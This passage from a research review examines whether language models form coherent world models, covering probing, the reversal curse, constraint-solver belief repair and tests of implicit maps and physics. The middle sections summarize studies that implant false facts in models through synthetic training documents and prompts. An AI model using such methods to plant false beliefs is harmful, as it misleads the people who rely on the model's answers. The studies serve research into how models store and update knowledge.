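*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, a study of charts, comes closer to showing an intermediate result that the model had but failed to use. It reports that a linear probe could reliably read the coordinates of data points from the image encoder even when the model answered wrongly. The models did much better when given the correct coordinates. Similarly, the model in the coloured-block study could use its own counts when it read them as text.

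Correct answers can also depend only weakly on the picture. Lan and Walter (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, degraded and partly covered the pictures in standard tests. The models' answers changed less than we would expect from their accuracy if they relied on fine visual detail. Some answers stayed the same even though the model's internal support for them had weakened.

### Lost in translation, or never worked out

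In text-only models, an answer can disappear much closer to the output. Wang, Adel and colleagues (*Lost in Multilinguality*, 2025) asked LLaMA2-7B and BLOOM-560M for the same facts in several languages. Asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, LLaMA2 answered "Toronto". The researchers then applied the model's output weights to its middle layers, which shows what word each layer would produce and needs no trained probe. The middle layers favored "Ottawa", in English.

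On average, when the models answered wrongly, the correct answer still rose towards the top of the list in the middle layers. A wrong answer then overtook it in the last few layers, where the models switch to the language of the question. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) similarly describes models first retrieving a fact in English and then translating it.

Wang and colleagues tested this account by replacing the last layers with a single linear function fitted to cases that the model got right. LLaMA2's average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1%, and BLOOM's from 43.2% to 51.7%. This is good evidence for weak coupling because the replacement used only information already in the model's activations. It corrected a net 16% of LLaMA2's errors and 15% of BLOOM's, so most of the errors either arose in earlier layers or needed a better replacement to correct them.

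With questions that take two steps, the model may never reach the right answer. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it has to get from the song to John Lennon, then to Yoko Ono. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, argue that models sometimes finish the first step so late that the remaining layers no longer contain what the second step needs. They copied the state of a later layer back into an earlier one, so that the model went through the layers in between again. In up to 66% of the cases the model had got wrong, at least one such copy led to the right answer.

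The 66% figure is generous because the researchers needed only one successful copy and had to know the right answer to recognize it. Still, the copied state contained nothing from outside the model. If Biran and colleagues are right, the model had both facts but never combined them, and a probe for "Yoko Ono" would have found nothing. A probe's failure therefore doesn't prove that a model relies on surface correlations.

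Researchers disagree about where models fail on these questions. Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, in *Back Attention*, trace many failures to the stage where the model extracts the requested attribute, such as the spouse. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, in *Too Late to Recall*, argue that a vision-language model has to recognize what is in a picture before it can recall anything about it, and that this extra step is why many such models recall facts less well than the language models inside them.

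A right answer doesn't prove that the model took both steps of a two-step question. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" only because her name often appeared near those words in its training text.

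### Labels and unused information

Most probes learn from examples that people have labelled, so a critic can say that the probe, not the model, has learned to tell true from false. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested this by training probes on Llama-3.1-8B and on a copy of it with random weights. On statements about animals, probes ranked a true statement above a false one 100% of the time for the real model and 50% to 58% of the time for the random copy. The probes therefore needed something the model had learned to do the task.

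Gekhman and colleagues also kept the facts in their training and test questions separate, so their probe couldn't have memorized the answers it later ranked. The comparisons of image patches and the readings of LLaMA2's middle layers used no labelled examples. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) trains probes without labels by requiring that a statement and its negation not both be true.

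A model may represent how often people assert a statement, or how widely they believe it, and a probe could do well by detecting that instead of truth. These results therefore don't show that a probe has found truth. The distinction matters most for popular misconceptions, which are false but widely believed and repeated.

The other objection is that a model may not use what a probe finds. El-Shangiti and colleagues tried to answer it by intervening in InternVL2-1B. When the model miscounted the objects in a picture, they pushed its activations away from the probe's direction for the stated count and towards its direction for the true count. Accuracy rose from about 27% to 46% on one set of pictures and by six to eight percentage points on two others. Pushing in random directions didn't help, and very strong pushes made the answers worse.

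The experiment shows that the model's answer depends on what the probe reads, at least in this one small model. It doesn't show that the model had the right count, because the researchers used the true count to decide which way to push. Pushing toward a wrong count might well have made the model give that count instead. The linear replacement for LLaMA2's last layers is better evidence, because it improved answers without being given the correct ones.

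### One probe for a statement and its negation

Finding the right answer to one question inside a model doesn't show that the model has a coherent picture of the world. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of knowledge would count a model as knowing that Paris is the capital of France without checking whether it also knows that Paris is in France. To test for coherence, we have to apply the same probe to statements that constrain each other.

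Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on their negations. A probe that only detects that "viper" and "reptile" often occur together will give a high score to both "A viper is a reptile" and "A viper is not a reptile", so it will tend to rank false negated statements above true ones. A probe for truth should rank the true ones higher.

The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B. They worked on four topics for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five for Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six for the version of that model trained to follow instructions. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier found that truth probes fail on negations, and they blamed the probes. Bao and colleagues reply that the weaker models lack a consistent representation of truth, since the same simple probes succeed on stronger models. This suggests that surface correlation may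 describe Llama-2-7B fairly well, though it describes larger models poorly.

But they counted any result better than chance as a success, and they only measured whether true negations ranked above false ones. Coherent probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 100%, but a probe could pass while giving them 90% and 60%, as long as it gave false negations lower probabilities.

The same probes also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" in Llama-3.1-8B, though less well with "or" on three of the topics. Bao and colleagues take this to require the model to apply the two words correctly. A much simpler process would be enough. Suppose the model ignores the joining word and just adds up how many of the two parts are true:

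| Parts that are true | Sum | "p and q" | "p or q" |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 2 | true | true |
| one | 1 | false | true |
| neither | 0 | false | false |

Within each column, every true statement has a higher sum than every false one, so the probe would get a perfect score on both tests. To find out whether the model distinguishes "and" from "or", we would have to compare the two columns in the middle row. "A viper is a reptile or a frog is a bird" should score higher than the same sentence with "and", but the sums are equal.

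Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, applied probes to implications. They gave models of 7 and 13 billion parameters a description of a picture, such as "Four children are playing in some water", and then a second statement, such as "The children are wet". A probe scored the second statement with and without the first. Adding the first statement should raise the score if it implies the second, lower the score if it contradicts the second, and leave the score unchanged if the two are unrelated.

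The probes generally responded to the first statement, but they often responded to irrelevant ones too, and sometimes moved the wrong way. The kind of error varied with the layer, the model and the type of statement. Implications therefore affect what these models represent as true, but the representations are not reliably consistent with them.

Schouten and colleagues then shifted the model's representation of the first statement along the direction the probe uses to measure truth, and the probe's score for the second statement changed too. This is better evidence of coupling than any match between two answers, because the researchers changed one representation and observed the effect on another. But the first statement was in the prompt, so the model could refer back to it while processing the second. A model answering from memory would have to connect two facts that it may have learned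 at very different points in training.

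## Whether a fact and its implication are stored together

If two answers draw on the same representation, changing it should change both answers. Researchers can test this by teaching a model a new fact. Suppose a model learns from one sentence that Alice's husband is Bob. If it stores the marriage as a single piece of information, it should also be able to name Bob's wife. If it has only learned to produce "Bob" after "Alice's husband is", it will have to learn separately who Bob's wife is.

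Researchers can also replace a fact that the model already has and check whether the answers that depend on it change. The two kinds of experiment have given rather different results. Models often miss the simplest implication of a new fact, yet a false fact can change answers that seem only distantly related to it.

### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues described the simplest failure. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time (for example, Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer), but given the parent, it correctly named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

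Nobody outside OpenAI knows the order in which GPT-4 read these names, so the researchers also trained models on invented people. One training sentence was "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". After such training, the models almost never gave the right name when asked who directed the film, and they gave it no higher probability than a random name.

GPT-4's scores are now mainly of historical interest. But in experiments from 2026, small models that learned a fact in one direction still scored near zero when tested in the other.

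The failure depends on where the model gets the fact. If the prompt contains the sentence about Barrington, strong models can often name the director. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen et al., 2025) found that models generally drew more flexible conclusions from information in the prompt than from the same information in training. So these models have the rule that connects "husband" to "wife", but they don't apply it to facts in their weights. Lampinen and colleagues got better results by letting a model draw inferences in the prompt and adding those inferences to the training data. Much like the retraining of 2019, this teaches the model the implications one at a time and doesn't necessarily link them to the original facts.

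### Why one direction leaves the other unchanged

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, explain the failure with a model that has only one layer. Its input is a subject and a relation, such as "Alice" and "husband". Its memory amounts to a table of numbers, W, with a column for each input and a row for each possible answer. The score of an answer is

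score(answer) = ½ W(answer, subject) + ½ W(answer, relation).

Suppose that Alice is married to Bob and Carol to Dan, and that the model trains only on the names of the husbands. The part of the table that matters then looks roughly like this:

| Answer | Subject: Alice | Subject: Carol | Subject: Bob | Subject: Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | | | 0 | 0 |
| Carol | | | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | high | low | | |
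| Dan | low | high | | |

The model can name Alice as Bob's wife only if Bob's column has a higher number for Alice than for Carol. But Bob appears in the training data only as an answer, so training doesn't make Alice's number higher than Carol's. The relation "wife" doesn't help identify Bob's wife either, because it adds the same amount to Alice's score whether the question is about Bob or Dan. Ma and colleagues prove that, under their simplifying assumptions, all the possible wives get exactly the same score.

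They also prove that the model can learn the reverse direction if the training data includes sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". This is surprising, since these sentences contain no information about who is married to whom. They help because training tends to find a table with a small nuclear norm, a measure of size that is lower when the rows resemble each other. We can see the effect with just Alice and Bob. Set each number that the training sentences require to 1, and let x be the missing number for the reverse direction:

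| Answer | Subject: Alice | Subject: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | x |
| Bob | 1 | 1 |

The nuclear norm of this small table is

√(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|).

The compactness measure is 2.24 when x is 0 and falls to its minimum of 2 when x is 1, so the most compact table includes the reverse fact, although no training sentence stated it. In this simplified model, the forward fact and its implication are linked.

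The results were less consistent in a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B. Ma and colleagues trained it on 100 invented couples, and its accuracy on the reversed questions rose from near zero to about 50%. But accuracy rose only when the extra sentence about Alice was "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". With "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned the reverse direction, and about 60% of the time it answered that Bob's wife was Bob. Accuracy also depended on the length of the names, reaching nearly 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers but only 10% when they were three tokens long.

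A model that had learned that marriage works in both directions should not need shorter names. The wording that worked also makes "Alice" the answer to a question about a wife, which never happens in the forward-only data. Perhaps the extra sentences helped partly by training the model to produce the right kind of answer.

### One entry or two

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied what changes inside a model when training removes the reversal curse. An ordinary language model learns to predict the next word. In masked training, the model instead fills in words hidden anywhere in a sentence, so it may see the film's title and have to produce the director's name.

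They used two forms of masked training. The first trains a model that can read the words on both sides of a blank. The second trains an ordinary next-word model on a sentence with blanks, followed by the complete sentence. The models saw many facts in both directions, but they saw the test facts in only one. Next-word training alone gave a reverse accuracy near zero. The other results were:

| Test | Masked model | Next-word model with masked text | Either model, if the first name is never hidden |
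|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

On the last two tests, the masked model was BERT-Large and the next-word model was Gemma-3 4B. They differ in size, design and earlier training, so the gap between 86.4% and 45.0% doesn't show that one method is better than the other.

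In the runs in the last column, the researchers hid other parts of the sentence but never the name at the start, so the model never had to fill in "Daphne Barrington". It got none of the reversed questions right. This suggests that masked training doesn't teach a model to reverse facts in general. When the model does succeed, it is because some of its training examples already require it to get from the film to the director.

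Another control makes the 0% harder to interpret. When Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid the second name during training, the masked model couldn't complete even the original forward sentence, although it had seen that name in every training example. A model may need practice producing a name before it can give it as an answer, so some of the failures on reversed questions could come from a lack of this practice, even if the model had stored a connection between the two names.

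To look for a shared representation, researchers recorded activations for 20 facts as the model was about to supply the missing name. They compared each fact with its reverse and with other facts. If both directions used one representation, the activations for a fact and its reverse should have been unusually similar, but they were far apart.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also considered that a model might turn a fact into its reverse by some regular step. They subtracted the activations for the reverse from those for the fact, and trained a linear probe to tell these differences from the differences between two separate facts. For the next-word model, the probe couldn't distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. For the masked model, it mostly confused reversals with pairs of facts about the same subject. They conclude that both models probably store a fact and its reverse as separate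 entries.

This is plausible, but the evidence doesn't settle it. One set of activations leads to the name of a film and the other to the name of a person, so they should differ even if both come from a single stored fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues reply that activations that share a fact should still be closer to each other than activations for unrelated facts. They acknowledge that their probe can detect only linear relations, and that the model might use a nonlinear step to go from one direction to the other.

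The models had learned more than an association between two names. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never answered "femp" when asked what glon are more dangerous than. A model that had only linked the two names might have given that answer.

An implication test would count BERT-Large as fairly consistent about the fictional celebrities, even if its two answers came from separate entries. Agreement between answers therefore doesn't show that they share a representation. Separate entries matter when a fact changes, because the model could update one and not the other. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, cite an earlier finding that when researchers edited a fact in a language model, its answer in the reverse direction did not change to match.

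### When both directions can share a memory

Wang and Sun suggest that the problem comes from how a model represents names. It builds one representation of Bob in its early layers when it reads his name, and another in its late layers when it is about to produce it. If the two aren't connected, the model can't easily combine what it learned about Bob as a subject with what it learned about him as an answer.

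In one experiment, each person or thing had its own learned vector instead of a name, so the model didn't have to recognize it from words. Ordinary transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, learned to reverse facts after seeing other facts in both directions. They usually ranked the right answer at or near the top, with an average reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98 (it would be 1 if the right answer always came first and 0.5 if it always came second). When the same facts used two-word names, the models got 0.0% of the reversed questions right.

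The usual design of a language model therefore doesn't prevent it from learning to reverse facts. Wang and Sun also built a model that predicts with the same representations it uses for reading, and it could reverse facts about named entities. It did worse when more entities shared a first or last name, and deeper versions scored near zero when 20 entities shared each name. Wang and Sun think learning about one entity disturbs the representations of others with similar names.

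Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, describe a case where one stored number serves both directions. Masked diffusion models generate text by filling in blanks in any order. In a one-layer version, the support that a visible word B gives to the answer A is

α × Y(A, B).

Here Y(A, B) is how strongly B predicts A, regardless of their positions, and α is the amount of attention from the blank to B. Learning to fill in the blank in "___ is B" with A increases Y(A, B). The reversed sentence "B is ___" uses the same Y(A, B), although its α may be different.

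Jeon and colleagues trained such models on pairs of letters in which the lowercase letter always came first, then put the capital first and asked for the lowercase letter. The models were right 34% to 56% of the time, depending on sequence length, while a comparable next-word model scored 0%. At one length, changing only how the model represented word positions produced scores from 11.5% to 99.8%.

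Coda-Forno and colleagues' results don't rule out such sharing in their models. The shared number grows only when the model has to produce A, so Jeon and colleagues' account also predicts failure when A is never hidden. One number in the weights could also contribute to two very different sets of activations. But BERT uses the kind of position encoding that gave the lowest scores in the letter test, so it may share less than other masked models.

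Even when the two directions share a memory, that memory may be quite crude, since a surface correlation can also be linked across two word orders. Y(A, B) records that B suggests A, but not whether A is B's wife or is more dangerous than B. Jeon and colleagues say their analysis doesn't explain how a model learns which relations it can reverse, or when this sharing leads it to reverse a fact wrongly.

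### Implanting a false fact

Reversal tests check whether a model that learns a new fact also learns its closest implication. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) looked for much more distant effects by implanting 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were believable, such as a false outcome for a recent vote, while others contradicted basic science.

They compared three methods. The first put the false fact in the prompt, using the most persuasive of 20 prompts written by Claude. The second, AlphaEdit, changes the weights directly so that the model gives a different answer about a subject, such as 450°F instead of 350°F as the best temperature for baking a cake. For the third, they had a language model write 40,000 documents per fact, including news articles and textbook passages that treated the fact as established, and trained Llama on these together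 with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Slocum and colleagues tested for the fact indirectly. For the cakes, the model had to write code for a smart oven, give advice on safety in commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. Another language model judged whether each response was more consistent with the false fact or the true one. The researchers also told the models that they had learned something false, asked them to criticize text that repeated the false fact, and had another model argue with them.

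| Method | Uses the false fact in related tasks | Keeps it when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | usually | often gives it up |
| Direct edit of the weights | seldom | seldom |
| Synthetic documents | usually, but less often for absurd facts | usually, except for absurd facts |

The direct edits often changed one aspect or consequence of a fact and left the rest alone, as we would expect if a fact and its implications were stored separately. But the comparison may understate how well direct editing works, because the method works best on short associations like "France" and "Paris". Slocum and colleagues had to break each story into single sentences, and the long phrases in those sentences made the edits less precise.

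The documents had much wider effects. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts those claims replaced as false. A reasoning model given more time to think switched between the false and true versions in at most 10% of cases.

But the change was incomplete for the least plausible facts. One model learned a false inverse cube law of gravity in place of the real inverse square law. It used the false law to solve physics problems and even to estimate how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Yet when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticize a text that stated this law, it could identify the law as false. The correct law was still available for that kind of question, as the fragmentation account predicts.

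A stricter probing test found differences in many other cases too. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes to separate truths from falsehoods, including the implanted ones. The probes detected most of the false facts in subjects they had not trained on, but they missed all the invented events from after the model's original training data ended and three of the five from before. When a probe succeeded, it may have detected something other than disbelief. For example, the synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages did, and that alone could make the facts they taught detectable.

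What the model learns also depends on the role it plays in training. Labelling the documents as false reduced belief only in the most absurd facts. But when the researchers trained a model on conversations in which it was told to pretend a fact was true, the fact did not carry over to its ordinary answers. The many-authors account would predict this, since the model could learn how a character answers without using that information when it speaks as itself.

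### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

Llama could use a false fact from a prompt in code and estimates, but the old fact remained in its weights. In one test, the prompt claimed that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion protections in 2022, although they had rejected it. When Slocum and colleagues told the prompted model to answer with what it really believed, it said that the amendment had failed. The model trained on documents still said that it had passed.

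Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found the same weakness in Qwen3-8B. When the original model went along with a false fact in the prompt, it nearly always said that the fact came from there. They also used a method that translates the activations of the middle layers into words. With a false fact in the prompt, words like "false" and "wrong" appeared more strongly than without it. (Because the original model wouldn't write as if the fact were true, the researchers ran this test on text that another model had written, which may have affected the result.)

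They then trained the model on documents about thousands of false facts, always putting the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt. Afterwards they put facts there that no training document had mentioned, and counted how often the model acted on them without citing the prompt. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The signs of disbelief in the middle layers nearly disappeared.

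When answering questions about causes and making rough estimates, the retrained model used most kinds of new facts almost as often as models trained on documents about the particular fact. It had seen no documents that stated the consequences of the new facts, so it had to work them out from the prompt. But it gave up the new facts more easily when a user pushed back.

When a prompt states that A is B, a model can infer that B is A and draw other conclusions, but it may drop the fact when challenged. A fact stored in the weights lasts longer, but the model may need training on many different texts before it uses the fact in related answers.

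### What varied documents add

A model trained on 40,000 documents about hot ovens may raise its estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs for either of two reasons. The documents may have changed a representation of cake baking that the model uses to answer many questions. Or enough of them may have discussed ovens, repairs and costs for the model to learn each consequence separately.

Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of a single description. More variety made little difference to the results on direct questions about the fact but greatly improved those on indirect questions. They conclude that varied documents force the model to integrate the fact with its other knowledge.

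This result fits separate learning just as well, because more varied documents also cover more consequences. The researchers generated the documents from descriptions that already included background, supporting arguments and possible implications. A model that learned 1,000 consequences separately should also do better on indirect questions than one that read the same description repeatedly.

Some of the published responses look more like repetition than inference. One false fact was that traders unconsciously choose prices based on the Fibonacci sequence. The description credited this to Dr. Elena Marconi and cited a study of 14 million trades. When a user asked whether finance students should take psychology courses, the trained model recommended them and mentioned Marconi and the 14 million trades. The recommendation follows from the false fact, but the supporting details came from the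 description.

A response can also mention a fact without using it. When asked to estimate the tuition revenue of courses that combine psychology and finance, a model given the Fibonacci theory in its prompt mentioned the theory but estimated about $23 million, close to the $23.4 million from the directly edited model, which ignored the theory. The model trained on documents estimated $66 million. Each estimate comes from a single response, so they could differ by chance, but they show why it would help to compare the numbers as well as the reasoning.

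Tests in other languages provide better evidence of sharing. The documents were all in English, but the models gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The documents can't have taught those answers one by one, which shows that questions in different languages draw on the same stored fact. But the questions were direct, so the results don't show that the fact is linked to its consequences.

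Training on documents doesn't always have distant effects, either. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports on models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The training changed the models' attitudes on directly related questions, but not their answers to loosely related ones or their behavior in other tasks. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because an attitude to factory farming may have less definite consequences than the temperature of an oven.

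A more direct test would be to remove every document that mentions wear, repairs or running costs before training the model on the false baking temperature. If the model's maintenance estimate still rose, the documents could not have taught it that consequence directly. The researchers could then retrain the model on the true temperature, again without mentioning costs, and check whether the estimate fell back.

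## Whether a model's answers or predictions fit a single possible world

A set of answers can be inconsistent even when every pair in it is consistent. Any two of Lewis's three beliefs about the street and the railroad could be true together, but there is no town in which all three are true. Tests that use pairs of questions, like those of 2019, can't detect this kind of inconsistency. A stricter test checks whether all of a model's answers could be true in a single situation.

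### Repairing a set of answers

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, describe a model that answered that oxygen is colorless, and then that it is blue. Asked what gas plants produce, it answered oxygen, but asked for the color of the gas that plants produce, it answered green. Their remedy left the model, called Macaw, unchanged. They stored its yes/no answers about 85 animals and plants in a separate memory, each with a weight that reflects the model's confidence. They also supplied 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", with a penalty for breaking each one. A program called a constraint solver then looked for the set of true/false labels with the lowest total cost:

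cost = (weights of the answers it reverses) + (penalties of the rules that remain broken).

In one of their examples, the model classified a pine as a tree, a plant and a vertebrate. Suppose the weights (invented here) are 0.9 for "tree", 0.6 for "plant" and 0.7 for "vertebrate". Breaking the rule that trees are plants carries a penalty of 0.8. Two more rules, that a plant is not a vertebrate and that a vertebrate is not a plant, each carry a penalty of 1.

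| Tree | Plant | Vertebrate | Reversed answers | Broken rules | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| no | no | yes | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The other four combinations each have a penalty of at least 1.6, so the solver reverses "vertebrate". Given only the contradictory pair, it would have reversed "plant", which has the lower weight. The answer about trees changes the result because it supports "plant".

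The same arithmetic can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this answer. Rats catch mice and have tails, and several weak rules linking such facts to cats together outweighed the correct answer.

After the repairs, the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied rose from 72.5% to 96.0%. Accuracy rose from 69.3 to 85.8 on the F1 scale, which combines the share of true statements that a model accepts with the share of accepted statements that are true. The original model accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true, and the false ones included the claim that a poodle is a bathroom. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from removing wrong "yes" answers.

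Kassner and colleagues labelled some statements in the answer key by hand and derived the other labels from the same rules that the solver used. The solver therefore moved the model's answers towards labels that already obeyed those rules, which makes the gain in accuracy less surprising.

In a later system, the rules came from the language model itself. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, asked a model to give reasons for each possible answer to a question, then asked whether it accepted those reasons and whether they implied the answer. They repeated this for the reasons, collecting an average of more than 350 statements per question. In one example, the model accepted both that giraffes give live birth and that spiders do, with more confidence in the claim about spiders. But it also accepted that spiders do not give live birth, and the solver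 used this to correct the answer.

| Set of questions | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

The answers became more coherent but hardly more accurate. The two systems used different models and questions, so we can't compare their gains directly. Still, the results suggest that much of the earlier gain in accuracy came from the knowledge people had put into the rules.

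Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, applied a similar method to more recent open models. They wrote 390 case files about matters such as schedules and access rights, each with five to eight related questions. A solver checked each new answer against the case file and the earlier answers, and the model revised any answers that conflicted. The share of case files whose answers could all be true together rose from 56% to 94%, while accuracy on single questions changed little.

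A score of 56% can reflect a fairly low error rate per question, because one bad answer fails the whole set. If errors were independent, a model with a 91% chance of avoiding a conflict on each of six questions would score about the same. The score also counts conflicts with the case file, so a set can fail even when its answers agree with each other. Answering "unknown" never creates a conflict, so a model that always did so would get a perfect score. Salla and colleagues checked for this and found that the share of "unknown" answers stayed between 17% and 19%.

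*ChaosBench-Logic* (2026) reports a similar gap but no repair for it. Models answered more than 90% of single questions about chaotic systems correctly but were much less coherent over several turns, even though the rules were as simple as "a chaotic system is deterministic".

### Whose world model the repaired answers express

With the solver turned off, Macaw will still classify a pine as a vertebrate. Kassner and colleagues were careful to attribute the improved beliefs to the overall system in 2021, and in 2023 they made no claim about how the language model reasons internally.

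By the definition used here, the overall system has something like a world model, because many answers draw on the stored beliefs and changing one belief can change others. In a small trial, people corrected the bad beliefs in the memory (six on average) after the first tenth of the questions. By the end, accuracy and consistency had each risen two points beyond the direct effect of the corrections. But the solver and the rules connect the beliefs to each other, so this doesn't show that the network connects them.

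The 2021 system also added Macaw's earlier answers to new questions as reminders, and this part reveals more about the network itself. Macaw answered that swallows have gills, but changed its answer to "no" when the researchers added its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. The reminder was enough for the network to connect the two facts, as weak coupling predicts. Selecting relevant reminders raised consistency from 72.5% to 81.0% without the solver. The method also spread mistakes. Given its wrong answer that a poodle is not a mammal, Macaw answered that a poodle is not a dog.

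### Two routes to the same corner

We can ask whether a network's predictions fit a single world even if it states no beliefs and only predicts the next move in a game or the next turn of a taxi. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) do this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A state contains everything that determines what can happen next. For a taxi with a known destination, the state is the current intersection and the destination.

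Their test has two parts, both based on a theorem by the mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode. If two histories lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, some continuation is possible after only one of them, and the model should allow it only after that one.

The continuations have to be long enough to reveal whether a model tracks the state of the world. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, though it keeps no record of the board. It can't make an illegal move until a column is full, so shorter sequences don't expose the problem.

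They then trained networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southeast", but not the map. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third from random walks.

| Measure | Shortest routes | Routes with traffic | Random walks |
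|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Same state, same continuations (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Finds continuations that separate states (1 is perfect) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |
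| Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced | 0% | 0% | 74% |

In the last three rows, the researchers simulated detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal ones. The networks trained on shortest routes and on routes with traffic found excellent routes when no turns were replaced, but a few detours were enough to make them fail.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by each network's routes. Their program added a nonexistent street only when a route needed one. Even for the network trained on random walks, the resulting map contained streets labelled northwest that led east, and others that would need flyovers. For comparison, they inserted random mistakes into correct routes at the network's error rate. Those routes produced a map much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just occasional mistakes in routes based on a correct map.

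The low scores come from a strict test. For each pair of histories, the researchers sampled up to 30 continuations after one and checked them after the other. The pair failed if any turn had a probability below 1%. If the samples were independent and equally likely to pass, a score of 0.50 would mean that each had a 97.7% chance of passing. The network trained on random walks may therefore have had a better map than its score suggests, which would also explain how it handled detours. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) avoids such thresholds by testing chess models on sequences chosen to make them fail.

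The other two networks also had less need to learn the whole map. A network trained on shortest routes should give a low probability to a legal turn away from the taxi's destination, because such turns almost never occur on those routes. The test penalizes the network for this. But the results with detours confirm that these networks lacked information a driver with a map would have.

Different training methods give better results on the same data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a network on the random walks to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. The network scored 0.71 on treating histories that lead to the same state alike. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) also reports better scores and more resistance to detours when networks learn to predict several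 turns at once. The impossible map therefore came partly from the training method, so it doesn't show that such networks are unable to learn a coherent map.

### Orbits and the law of gravity

A network can also make nearly perfect predictions without learning the law that produced the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted their next positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Kepler could predict orbits from their geometry, but Newton explained them with a law of gravity that also applies to other problems. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law.

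They trained the network further to predict the force on a planet, reasoning that it should need few examples if it had learned Newton's mechanics. Its predictions were poor. They then searched for the formula that best described those predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the best formula was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Each of the five samples gave a different formula. A comparison model that received the masses, velocities and relative positions directly recovered the correct law every time.

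The comparison model had an advantage. The network saw only positions, and a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the network may not have been able to work out the mass, which the force depends on. That could explain some errors in the size of the force, but not why the formulas failed to show the force falling with the square of the distance, because the distance can be calculated from the positions.

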